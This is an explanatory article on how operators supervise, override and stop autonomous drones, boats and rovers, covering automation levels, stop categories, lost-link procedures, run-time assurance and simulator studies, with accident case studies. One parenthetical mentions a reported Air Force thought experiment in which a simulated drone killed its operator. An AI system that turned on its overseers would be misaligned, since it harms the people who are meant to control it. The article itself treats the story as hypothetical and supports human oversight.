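# Human override and intervention in autonomous robotic missions

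## What it means to intervene in a robot's mission

Human intervention in an autonomous robotic mission is any action by which the operator, the person supervising the robot, changes what it is doing during the mission. The robot may be a drone, a ground vehicle, a boat or a spacecraft, and its own software carries out most of the mission. Some interventions are slight, such as setting a new waypoint or lowering the speed limit. An override replaces a decision the software has made with the operator's command. In a takeover, the operator steers the robot directly for a time.

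In plain remote control, the machine makes no decisions for a person to override. Someone who flies a drone by joystick, for example, makes every turn by hand.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an autonomous machine, watches it and steps in when needed. The definition in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research survey from the US National Academies, also includes diagnosing the problem before acting on it.

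Suppose one operator supervises four drones surveying an industrial site. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who did much to develop the theory of supervisory control, divided such a job into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists them in their usual order. The operator first plans the routes, then instructs the drones by loading the routes, site boundary and height limits. During the flight, the operator monitors the drones and intervenes if one departs from the plan. Afterwards, the operator learns from the flight and plans the next one better. Chen and colleagues note that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on the quality of the planning and instruction, so careful preparation can reduce the need to intervene during the flight.

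Drones that can fly their survey routes unaided may still need a person to watch them and intervene. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) argue that people must keep the ability to override military robots to keep the system safe, to adapt when a commander's goals change, to avoid firing on friendly troops, and to cope with events that the automation cannot handle. They also hold that a human is always responsible for the outcome. Apart from the point about friendly fire, all of this applies to a survey as well. The site's owner may want the flight stopped halfway, or a crane may stand where the map shows open air.

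Civil regulators particularly emphasize unforeseen events. According to *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a guidance note from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a drone that flies predetermined routes needs a remote pilot to take control when something happens that it wasn't programmed to handle.

There is good reason to keep a person for situations the designers could not design for, but the job is hard because the operator has little to do until one of those situations arises. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as the "ironies of automation". As the National Academies summarise the idea, more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial, but also makes the human less likely to have the manual skills for it.

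### Ten levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and how much the person does. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms and distinguished ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Later writers have reworded the scale several times. Chen and colleagues use the following version.

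| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the operator makes all decisions and takes all actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
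| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Makes all decisions, acts, and ignores the operator |

The middle levels are the important ones for intervention. Suppose one of the four survey drones has a weakening battery and its software selects an early return to base. At level 5, the drone requests approval and continues the survey until the operator grants it. At level 6, a countdown appears on the operator's screen, and the drone turns for home when the countdown ends unless the operator has vetoed the move. At level 7, the drone turns for home and notifies the operator afterwards.

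Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, which is common for someone with three other drones to watch. An inattentive operator delays a good action if the drone needs approval, and lets a bad one through if the drone proceeds unless vetoed within a time limit. Neither level is safer in general. A designer would probably want a drone with a failing battery to land without waiting for permission, but to wait for permission before crossing a public road. A veto is also useful only if the countdown is long enough for a person to notice it, understand it and respond.

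At level 7 the operator can no longer prevent the action, only reverse it or limit the damage. This is acceptable when the action is reversible, and sometimes necessary when no person could react fast enough, but it can also go badly. In June 2019 an experimental aircraft with eight lift motors shook harder during a test flight than its designers had allowed for. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the vibration set off the ground-sensing system. The autopilot switched from its landing mode to "ground" mode and commanded a lower rotor speed, and the aircraft lost the thrust holding it up. An operator who learned of that command only afterwards could have done very little about it.

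Above level 7, the operator first loses information, and loses the authority to stop the robot only at level 10. At level 9, a stop button may still work, but the operator may never receive the message that would give a reason to press it.

A single automation level, such as "level 7", rarely describes a whole robot, so it helps to know which decision the level refers to. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four stages of a task, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Their example is THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which has relatively high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, so that a human controls the execution. They add that designers can rarely reach the top of the scale except for simple control functions. A survey drone, for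 example, corrects its motor speeds many times a second without asking anyone, but may need approval to leave its planned area.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about military robots and drones often use broader terms. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. An operator is in the loop if the machine cannot act without them, as at levels 1 to 5. An operator is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Level 6 fits this description best, and levels 7 to 9 fit it less and less well because the operator finds out later or not at all. At level 10 the operator is out of the loop.

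Definitions of "human on the loop" vary. The National Academies reserve "on the loop" for highly automated systems that work too fast, or in too great a volume, for a person to keep up. Under their definition, nobody expects the operator to intervene before an error occurs, and the operator may only be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. This is much less control than the phrase suggests to most readers, so a buyer who sees it in a specification should ask whether the human can act before an error or only after it.

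"Out of the loop" can mean that an operator has no way to intervene. The National Academies use it to mean that an operator has lost situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who work with automated systems tend to be slower to detect a problem and then slower to understand it. An operator who approves every request by reflex has the authority to intervene but is not paying enough attention to use it well, which is one reason that meaningful human control is a stricter standard than the presence of a person at the controls.

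Lawmakers have adopted the meaning that concerns authority. EU drone rules (EUR-Lex, 2025) define an "autonomous operation" as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the matching British rule, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, distinguishes this from automatic flight, in which the drone follows preprogrammed instructions and the pilot can still intervene. The guidance also excludes preprogrammed emergency procedures from autonomous operation, such as an automatic return to base when the drone loses its command link, even though the pilot cannot intervene while the link is down.

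EASA's note uses "autonomous" in yet another sense, for a drone that can handle unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. Such a drone could still obey a stop command, so the label is a poor guide to whether an operator can intervene. That depends on whether a command sent now would reach the robot and take effect.

### Where misbehaviour comes from

Misbehaviour here means robot behaviour that departs from what the operator intends. The word does not imply malice or a malfunction.

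Steering commands cannot help a drone whose motors have stopped. In June 2021, the motors of an Amazon delivery drone failed during a test flight in Oregon, and the drone fell 160 feet (about 49 metres) and started a fire in a field of wheat stubble, as DroneXL (2022) reported from a US aviation authority document.

In other cases the hardware and software work as designed, but the robot is in a situation its designers did not plan for. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated by tracking visible features on the ground, and its designers had planned for flat, pebbly terrain. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, it flew over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. NASA (2024) considers it most likely that the navigation system found too little to track, so the helicopter came down with too much sideways speed and broke its rotor blades. The flight lasted about 32 seconds and a radio signal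 takes minutes to reach Mars, so the only useful human intervention would have been to decide before take-off not to fly there.

A robot can also correctly carry out a mistaken instruction. In July 2023 mission controllers sent the space probe Voyager 2 planned commands that inadvertently pointed its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe could then neither receive commands nor send data, so controllers had lost their normal means of correcting the error. NASA (2023) reported that they transmitted a corrective command anyway, as an interstellar "shout", and waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. If it had failed, they would have had to wait until October, when the NASA team expected the probe to reset its orientation automatically.

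Wrong instructions are hard to catch because the robot has no fault to report. Before a 500-drone light show in Orlando in December 2024, every system showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the safety fence too close to the audience. Drones collided, and one seriously injured a child. The pilot judged that pausing the show would be riskier than letting it continue, and the remaining drones landed without further incident.

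### Who changes the level

The level of automation can change during a mission. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review, classifies systems by how that level is set.

In fixed, or static, automation, designers divide the work between human and machine in advance, and that division does not change. An aircraft autopilot is one example. The pilot can intervene by switching it on or off, but it is still fixed automation because, while on, it does the same share of the work in calm air as in an emergency.

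With adaptable automation, the operator changes the level of automation during the mission. The operator of the survey drones might let all four avoid obstacles without approval, then start requiring approval for the one working near a road.

In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level of automation in response to events or to signs of the operator's state or performance. For example, if the operator has left two alerts unanswered, the software might stop requiring approval and start acting after a countdown.

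Adaptable and adaptive automation differ in whether the operator or the system decides to change the level of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues describe this as a question of who is "in charge" of the adaptation, and they see a drawback either way. Operators who set the level themselves take on extra work, possibly when they are least able to handle it. If the system sets it, operators may not be able to predict what the system will do. This matters for intervention because someone about to override a robot needs to know how much the robot is currently doing on its own.

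Parasuraman and colleagues suggest intermediate designs in which, at least at first, an adaptive system either asks permission before it invokes more automation or announces that it will do so unless the operator overrides it. These are levels 5 and 6 applied to the choice of level itself. The researchers would allow specific responses without permission for safety or to protect a crew.

### Four drones and a boundary

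Four survey drones are flying separate routes while one operator watches them all on a map. One drone, flying at 10 metres per second, turns towards the site boundary, which is 120 metres ahead. There are people on the other side.

The map shows that the drone has turned, but not why. A sensor may have failed, the software may be handling a situation its designers never considered, or the drone may be correctly following a waypoint that someone entered wrongly that morning. The operator has to decide what to do while still watching the other three drones in flight.

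## Choosing the commands an operator can give and getting them to the robot

The operator whose drone is heading for the site boundary can use only the commands that the designers provided. Some, such as stop, require the operator to know little more than that something is wrong, but direct steering requires knowing where the drone is, what is around it and often what has failed. This operator can't yet tell why the drone turned, so a command that works without a diagnosis is very useful.

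Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by mental effort, using a self-parking car as an example. Halting the car until a group of preschoolers has passed takes the driver the least effort. Parking by hand takes more, and changing a rule, such as how far from a tree the car should reverse direction, takes more still. Steering a distant robot probably belongs higher on this scale than parking by hand, because a drone operator is looking at a symbol on a map, while the driver can see the tree and already knows how to park.

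### Stop

A stop command sends the robot to its safe state, the condition it adopts when something interrupts its mission. For a ground robot, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. Stopping is the wrong choice on a railway crossing, or wherever drivers expect the way to be clear.

When several robots share an area, a stop command for one of them should also warn or stop its neighbours, because a stopped robot can be hit. Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one autonomous boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second autonomous boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed. Nobody had commanded the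 first boat to stop, but a commanded stop would have left it just as exposed.

An aircraft can't pull over to the side of the road, as Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, two Australian professors of aerospace and robotics, point out in ScienceAlert. A multirotor drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts. A fixed-wing aircraft can't even do that, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air. The closest it can come to stopping is to fly in a circle of radius

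r = v² / (g tan φ),

where v is its speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 25 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 110 metres, so the "stopped" aircraft needs a clear patch of air more than 220 metres wide. Eventually it has to land, and Mejias and Roberts note that the closest landing site is not always the safest.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power that drives the machine. The standard does not cover aircraft, so the last column below is only a loose comparison.

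| Stop category | Drive power | Ground robot | Multirotor drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Loses drive; brakes or friction bring it to rest | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slows under control, then loses drive power | Lands, then switches off its motors |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | Slows under control, and its motors can hold it in place | Hovers |

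ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, permits only stop categories 0 and 1. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a fault could set the machine moving again. The standard also requires that the emergency stop take priority over all other functions and that resetting the button not restart the machine by itself.

A category 0 stop is better if the control system may be faulty, because a category 1 stop relies on that system to slow the robot. A category 1 stop is better if sudden loss of power would make the robot tip over, drop a load or roll further than it would under controlled braking. A robot that works on slopes needs brakes that engage when the power goes off.

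### Pause, return and veto

A pause holds the robot where it is and keeps the mission in memory so that the robot can resume it. This gives the operator time to find out what is wrong. The robot uses battery charge while it waits, and it must be able to hold its position.

That last condition was not met in July 2023, when a swarm of 500 light-show drones flew over a harbour in Melbourne. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that the drones met winds of more than twice their published limit of 8 metres per second. About 90 seconds after commanding the launch, the pilot ordered the swarm to hold position. The command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. A second attempt, five seconds later, reached every drone still connected, but they could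 not hold position in that wind. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the water.

The pilot had no good alternative by then. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so ordering the whole swarm to return would probably have caused many collisions, and landing would have put them in the harbour. The better opportunity came fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, when 45 were already showing errors and the swarm was still above its launch site on land.

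A return command brings the robot back to a known place, usually where it started. The operator must know that the robot can navigate, has enough energy, and won't cross anything dangerous. A return command is the wrong choice if the navigation system has failed, and often if the aircraft is failing. On 1 June 2026, a police drone over West Bridgford in England displayed a warning to land and check its motor arms. The pilot began flying it back from 355 metres away. Nine seconds later the drone reported a propulsion fault, then spun out of control and fell onto a residential street, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026). An immediate landing would not have saved this drone, because a descent from 380 feet (116 metres) at 5 metres per second takes 23 seconds. In a slower failure, landing on the nearest empty ground instead of flying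 home could keep the drone from falling on someone.

Before vetoing a robot's proposal, the operator needs to understand both the proposal and what the robot will do instead. If the operator vetoes a drone's early return to base, the drone keeps flying on a weakening battery, so the veto is a mistake if continuing is more dangerous than returning. Herrmann's scheme includes rejections that lapse after a deadline or when new information arrives. A designer could use this to let the drone propose the return again after it has used another 5% of its charge.

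### New plans and direct steering

A new waypoint tells the robot where to go, and its software controls the flight. The operator must know that the destination and the path to it are clear. Changing a route to avoid one hazard can create another. Before the Melbourne show, the pilot raised and shifted the flight paths to clear a boat's mast. This took ten minutes and a colleague's help because the pilot had not used that function before. The change put the top of the show at 126 metres, above the approved limit of 120. A new waypoint also won't fix a faulty position estimate, since the robot will go to the wrong place while reporting no problem.

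When an operator gives a robot a new task, such as "survey the east side first", the robot works out its own route. In recent tests, operators commanded an autonomous Airbus cargo helicopter over a satellite link from up to 70 miles away. TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'* reports that in one exercise the helicopter planned a route around a restricted area that appeared during the flight. The operator needs to know less about the terrain but more about how the planning software will interpret the request. If that software caused the misbehaviour, giving it another task may only cause more misbehaviour.

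Lowering the level of automation, for example by requiring approval for every turn, affects only the robot's next decisions. It is useful when the robot makes unreliable decisions but flies well, and it requires the operator's attention for as long as it lasts. It is a poor response to the drone heading for the boundary, which might keep going while it waits for approval of the next turn. Herrmann recommends that such changes expire after a set time or event, so that nobody has to remember to undo them.

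Direct steering lets the operator do things the designers never anticipated, but it also requires the most knowledge, including which way the robot is facing and how quickly it responds. Frizell and Weir (2024) argue in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that automation tends to fail quickly and in complex situations, so it hands control to people just when they are least able to use it. A badly handled takeover can itself cause an accident. Direct steering is generally the wrong choice over a slow link or for an operator who has only just looked at the screen.

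Preparation helps a little. The Melbourne crew had a hand controller that could steer one drone or all of them. Their checklist included setting its throttle to 50% before launch, so that a drone would have enough power to hover when someone took it over.

### Flight termination

Flight termination ends a flight by destroying the aircraft or shutting off its motors. It takes only one switch, but the operator must know what lies below and be confident that no gentler command will work. In Melbourne, the copilot used it on a drone that was flying away from the swarm. If the operators can't terminate the flight themselves, someone else may have to. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that the US Air Force had to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009.

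A drone without power keeps moving forward as it falls. If the survey drone is 50 metres up and flying at 10 metres per second, it will take about 3.2 seconds to reach the ground and travel 32 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. It will land inside the site if the operator cuts the motors 120 metres from the boundary, but among the people on the other side if the operator waits until it is 20 metres away.

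The other danger is that an operator will give a command by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a Pentagon test report in which a wire from an operator's headset pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout helicopter's self-destruct mechanism, though the blog also calls the press coverage sensational. Designers can guard against such accidents by requiring two separate actions, such as lifting a cover and then turning a switch. They should not require both for a pause, because delaying a pause does more harm than triggering one by mistake.

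### From the button to the motor

When the operator presses "pause", the ground station first has to direct the command to the right drone. The failed command in Melbourne suggests that a button for stopping everything should work without the operator selecting anything. The ground station then transmits the command over the command link, which may be a direct radio connection, a mobile network or a satellite.

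The drone must check that the message comes from its own operator, or anyone with a suitable transmitter could command it. MAVLink, a message protocol used in many small drones, offers an optional signature for this purpose. The ground station and drone share a secret key. The ground station adds a timestamp and a short code to each message, calculating the code from the key, the message and the timestamp. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. It also discards messages with old timestamps, so an attacker can't record a genuine command and resend it later.

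Authentication can confirm who sent a command but not whether they meant to send it. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat out of a California harbour for a US Navy test when the towed boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the autonomous boat's engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*), but the Navy did not clarify whether a person or a malfunction was responsible.

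An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still tied to the boat towing it. The captain had no way to take control. Reuters, citing one anonymous person with direct knowledge, attributes this accident and the July collision to software failures and human error, so the mistaken message may not be the whole explanation. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently.

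Once the drone accepts the pause command, its software has to give it priority over the planner, the part of the software that decides where to go next. A planner may issue new speed commands many times a second. If the drone treats "pause" as just another speed command, the planner's next message will cancel it. The pause must therefore lock the planner out until the operator releases it. (A widely shared 2023 story about a simulated US Air Force drone that killed its operator described what the Air Force called a "hypothetical thought experiment", as reported by Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.)

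All of this still depends on the drone's main software, which can't process a stop command if it has frozen. A serious design therefore includes a second stop path with its own receiver and power supply, wired directly to a switch that cuts power to the motors. The two paths must not share sensors either. In 2021 a drone near Sydney's Darling Harbour flew away at full speed and smashed a hotel window, slightly injuring a guest. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that electromagnetic interference had made the compass fail. The pilot's controls and the automatic return function both depended on that compass, so the drone stopped responding to the pilot and couldn't return on its own.

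For ground robots, the simplest independent stop uses a continuous signal from a transmitter. If the signal disappears for any reason, including a flat transmitter battery, the robot loses drive power and stops. The same design would make a drone fall whenever a building blocked the signal. A drone's motors should therefore cut off only when they receive a command to do so, and the crew has to test before each flight that the command still gets through.

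Finally, the operator needs to know whether the command worked. An acknowledgement from the drone shows only that it received the message, so the operator also needs to see its speed falling to know that it is stopping. The Melbourne software displayed a pop-up if a command failed to reach the drones, but the pilot had to dismiss it before doing anything else.

### When the link fails

A robot usually detects a lost link by counting the seconds since the last message from its ground station. After a set time, it begins a procedure chosen before the mission. A ground robot can normally stop. A drone may hover in case the link returns, land where it is, fly home, or continue its mission. A short time limit causes needless interruptions whenever the signal drops briefly, while a long one lets a misbehaving drone travel further. The best procedure can also change during a flight, because landing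 immediately may be sensible over a field but disastrous over a motorway.

The procedures a robot follows when it loses contact are software, and they can fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing over a tonne, about 75 minutes after it took off from a base in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal, it should have returned to base but flew northwest. A Navy commander quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* also described a program for an immediate return and landing, though Engadget wrote that the helicopter should have circled.

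The helicopter travelled 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered restricted airspace around Washington. The operators then switched to another ground control station, restored the link and commanded it to land, according to a Navy captain's statement quoted in The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010). CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the city. Regaining control took about 30 minutes, according to a New York Times report cited by IEEE Spectrum. The Navy blamed a software flaw. The second ground station saved the aircraft after both the original link and the automatic procedure had failed, which is a good argument for having a second station and for deliberately cutting the link during flight tests.

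A robot can also lose the signals it uses to work out its position. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year, so the explanation so far comes mainly from SkyMagic, the company that flew the drones. SkyMagic told SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*) that an unexpected change in radio frequency had made the drones' positioning less accurate. Some drones began automatic landings. Others reached the geofence, a virtual boundary stored in their software, and shut down.

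The pilots then held the fleet in the air, checked that it was stable and sent the unaffected drones home, according to a company statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. If this account is right, the pause worked in Sydney because most of the drones could still hold their positions, unlike those in Melbourne.

Nobody reported an injury, and SkyMagic said no drone had crossed the safety boundary. But Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* that six drones came down on boardwalks and a bridge. A procedure that lands a drone wherever it happens to be is safe only over areas that the organisers have kept clear of people.

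### Run-time assurance

Engineers often cannot prove that complex software will behave safely in every situation. Run-time assurance lets them use it anyway. A monitor watches the robot and, if the robot approaches a safety limit, hands control to a much simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the standards organisation ASTM later published a standard practice for aircraft, F3269.

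The monitor must switch while the simple controller still has room to act. For a drone flying straight at a boundary, it should switch at a distance of

d = vτ + v² / (2a) + m,

where v is the drone's speed, τ is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking deceleration and m is a safety margin. Take the survey drone at 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 10 metres. It covers 5 metres before it starts to brake and 20 while braking, so the monitor should take over 35 metres from the boundary. At first the drone is 120 metres away. The operator has 8.5 seconds to do something more sensible than an emergency stop, and the people beyond the boundary don't depend on the operator managing it.

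The Melbourne drones had a crude version of this arrangement. A drone that crossed the geofence tried to return, and if it stayed outside, its motors shut down. Each step was simple enough to test. But the geofence could not prevent collisions inside it, because run-time assurance enforces only the limits that have been specified.

The monitor can also be wrong. If it uses the same faulty position estimate as the planner, it won't detect that the drone is near the boundary. A false reading can trigger it when nothing is wrong, much as vibration caused the experimental aircraft with eight lift motors to switch to its "ground" mode in flight. A strong tailwind can make the braking distance longer than the engineers assumed.

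Designers also have to decide whether the monitor can overrule the operator. On the F-16 fighter, an automatic system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up if it is about to hit the ground, but the pilot can override it. This makes sense for a pilot who can see the terrain. A drone operator working from a map has less reason to overrule the monitor, although there should still be some way to cross a boundary that someone has drawn in the wrong place.

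### Commanding a rover on Mars

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If a rover sent a picture of itself starting to slide, a stop command from Earth would arrive at least six minutes after the slide began. Mission teams therefore intervene between command cycles. They typically study the data from the rover's last day of work, write and check a new plan, and send it in time for the next Martian morning.

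The team builds the stop command into the plan by setting limits in advance, such as how far the rover may tilt or how much its wheels may slip. If the rover exceeds a limit, it halts and waits for instructions. This works well because a parked rover is fairly safe. Ingenuity, the Mars helicopter, could not stop and wait in the middle of a flight.

When onboard fault protection detects a more serious problem, it abandons the plan, conserves power, keeps the electronics warm and tries to stay in contact with Earth. This protection can also fail. In January 2004, a flash memory problem made the Spirit rover's computer restart repeatedly, and the rover stayed awake at night, draining its batteries. Controllers recovered it by commanding it to start up without that memory. Like an independent stop path on a drone, the command worked because it avoided the part that had failed.

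Software now handles some rover planning and decisions that people used to handle. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints chosen by a generative AI model, a job human planners normally do. Engineers first tested the commands on a digital replica of the rover, so people could still reject the route before sending it. NASA also said in 2025 that its Curiosity rover could now save power by going to sleep early, without waiting for a command, if it finished its tasks ahead of schedule.

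Sometimes operators cannot intervene at all. Around January 2026, Mars passed behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and NASA stopped sending commands to its rovers for some weeks because solar interference could have corrupted them on the way. The teams had to upload the rovers' instructions beforehand, and onboard fault protection was the only safeguard until contact resumed.

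## What happens when operators are held to fixed automation

During a mission, the operator can use only the commands that the designers chose beforehand. Suppose the four survey drones accept only preprogrammed behaviours, such as "survey this strip" and "return to base". If one of them handles a strip badly because of the crane, the operator can cancel the behaviour or choose another, but can't guide the drone around the crane. The drones have fixed automation, and the operator has a restricted interface. An interface that accepts only waypoints is just as restricted, because the operator could avoid the crane but would also have to place every turn for all four drones.

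In simulator experiments, operators generally do better with flexible interfaces, which let them choose between commands, than with fixed automation. This advantage can disappear when one person has too many robots to supervise.

### Delegating with plays

Several of these experiments used Playbook, an interface in which the operator delegates work to robots by calling "plays", much as a sports coach does. Each play is a preprogrammed behaviour for one or more robots, and the software works out the details.

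Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes an example play, "overfly target". When the operator calls it, the software finds an aircraft, gets it airborne, plans a route to the target and takes pictures. The operator can also command a single step, such as "fly to target", or enter the waypoints one by one. Miller calls this choice the level of abstraction.

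Two other choices affect how much the operator hands over. The level of aggregation is how many aircraft or other resources the software may use, and the level of authority is how much it may do without the operator's approval. Authority can vary within a single play. The operator might require approval for take-off, let the software fly the route without approval, and allow it only to make recommendations about the photographs.

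Miller points out that Sheridan's ten levels describe authority but not the size of the task. Two drones could both work at level 5, where the machine needs approval before it acts, but one might request approval for a single waypoint and the other for an entire mission. The operator who approves the entire mission delegates far more to the machine.

### One operator, four robots or eight

In RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture-the-flag, one person commands a team of robots and tries to take the flag of an opposing team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reported three experiments in which people commanded up to eight robots in RoboFlag using plays, waypoints or both.

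In one experiment, where participants could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend, the Playbook interface raised their success rate and shortened their missions. In another, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they rated their workload slightly higher.

The remaining experiment compared eight interfaces, which *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes in detail. A waypoint sent a robot to a point on the map. A play made it circle in attack, circle in defence or patrol the border. A "superplay" gave several robots a joint offensive, defensive or mixed strategy. The interfaces also differed in how many robots a single command could control.

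| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots at once | Any number the operator selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays only | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Superplays only | Not tested | Restricted | Flexible |
| Free choice of all three | Not tested | Not tested | Flexible |

Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but Parasuraman and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared with eight. Furukawa, who worked on the experiment, describes the advantage as "eliminated" in one passage and "somewhat reduced" in another, so a small advantage may have remained.

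Furukawa's explanation is that flexibility itself adds work. An operator with free choice must first decide what kind of command to give and which robots should receive it. That is manageable with four robots, but with eight the operator has more to watch and less time for each decision. Participants reported higher workload with eight robots. They also reported higher workload with waypoints alone than with plays or superplays, even when they could choose how many robots to command.

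Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator. The model split the job into recognising the situation, deciding what to do, and giving a command, then estimated the mental effort of each step. Furukawa ran it 1,000 times for each interface and team size, simulating 60 seconds of play per run. The estimates followed much the same pattern as participants' ratings, with particularly high workload for free choice over eight robots.

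This is weaker support than it seems, because Furukawa built part of the result into the model's assumptions. Furukawa assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and that eight robots need manual intervention more often than four. For waypoints sent to a selected group, for example, the assumed probability of intervention was 0.2 with four robots and 0.4 with eight. The first run underestimated workload for the interfaces that commanded all robots at once, and the match improved after Furukawa changed the assumed probabilities for those interfaces. The model therefore shows that workload could explain the result, but it can't rule out other explanations.

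Designers who test with only a few robots may draw the wrong conclusions about a larger team. The limit probably isn't eight for every team, since eight slow ground robots that rarely need help might be easier to supervise than three fast drones near a motorway.

### Time to change strategy

An operator who decides to intervene also needs time to carry out the new strategy. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman found in *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2006) that switching strategies took operators less time with a flexible interface than with fixed automation.

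*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews laboratory studies in which people switched between simple tasks for an hour or more. In most of them, the extra time and errors caused by switching grew as people tired, although one study found no such interaction. Warning people of a switch or giving them time to prepare reduced the extra time and errors. An operator may therefore need longer to change strategy near the end of a long shift than at the start, especially if nothing on the screen warns that a change is coming.

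### Working around brittle automation

The RoboFlag researchers attribute the benefit of flexibility mainly to the brittleness of automation, which works well in the conditions its designers expected and badly outside them. An operator who watches a play for long enough learns where it goes wrong. A flexible interface lets the operator keep using the play where it works and steer the robots with waypoints where it doesn't. An operator limited to plays can see the problem coming but has no command to deal with it.

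On the survey site, the strip-survey behaviour might work everywhere except beside the crane, where the drone turns too wide. An operator who knows this could place three waypoints to get the drone past the crane and let the software fly the rest of the strip. If the interface accepts only preprogrammed behaviours, the operator must either accept the wide turn or leave the strip unsurveyed.

The explanation fits the finding that the Playbook interface helped against an unpredictable opponent, because a fixed play is most likely to fail when the opponent does something unexpected. It may also explain the result with eight robots, since operators must notice a weakness before they can work around it, and they have less time to watch each robot when they have twice as many.

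The problem with an interface that offers only waypoints is effort rather than brittleness. The operator can route a robot around anything but has to do everything by hand. Better plays would help an operator who has only plays, but one who has only waypoints needs some automation to take over the routine work.

These results warrant caution because the RoboFlag samples were small and drawn from students, and the experiments discussed here come from overlapping groups of researchers working with one game. Losing a robot in a simulation has no real consequences, so participants may have taken risks that a drone pilot wouldn't. The experiments are also about twenty years old. Newer planning software may handle more situations, which would reduce the need for workarounds. But if it fails less often and less predictably, operators will have fewer chances to learn its weak points.

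The general direction of the results is more believable than the limit of eight robots. The mechanism requires only that the automation has weaknesses and that the operator can recognise them and has time to respond, so it isn't specific to capture-the-flag.

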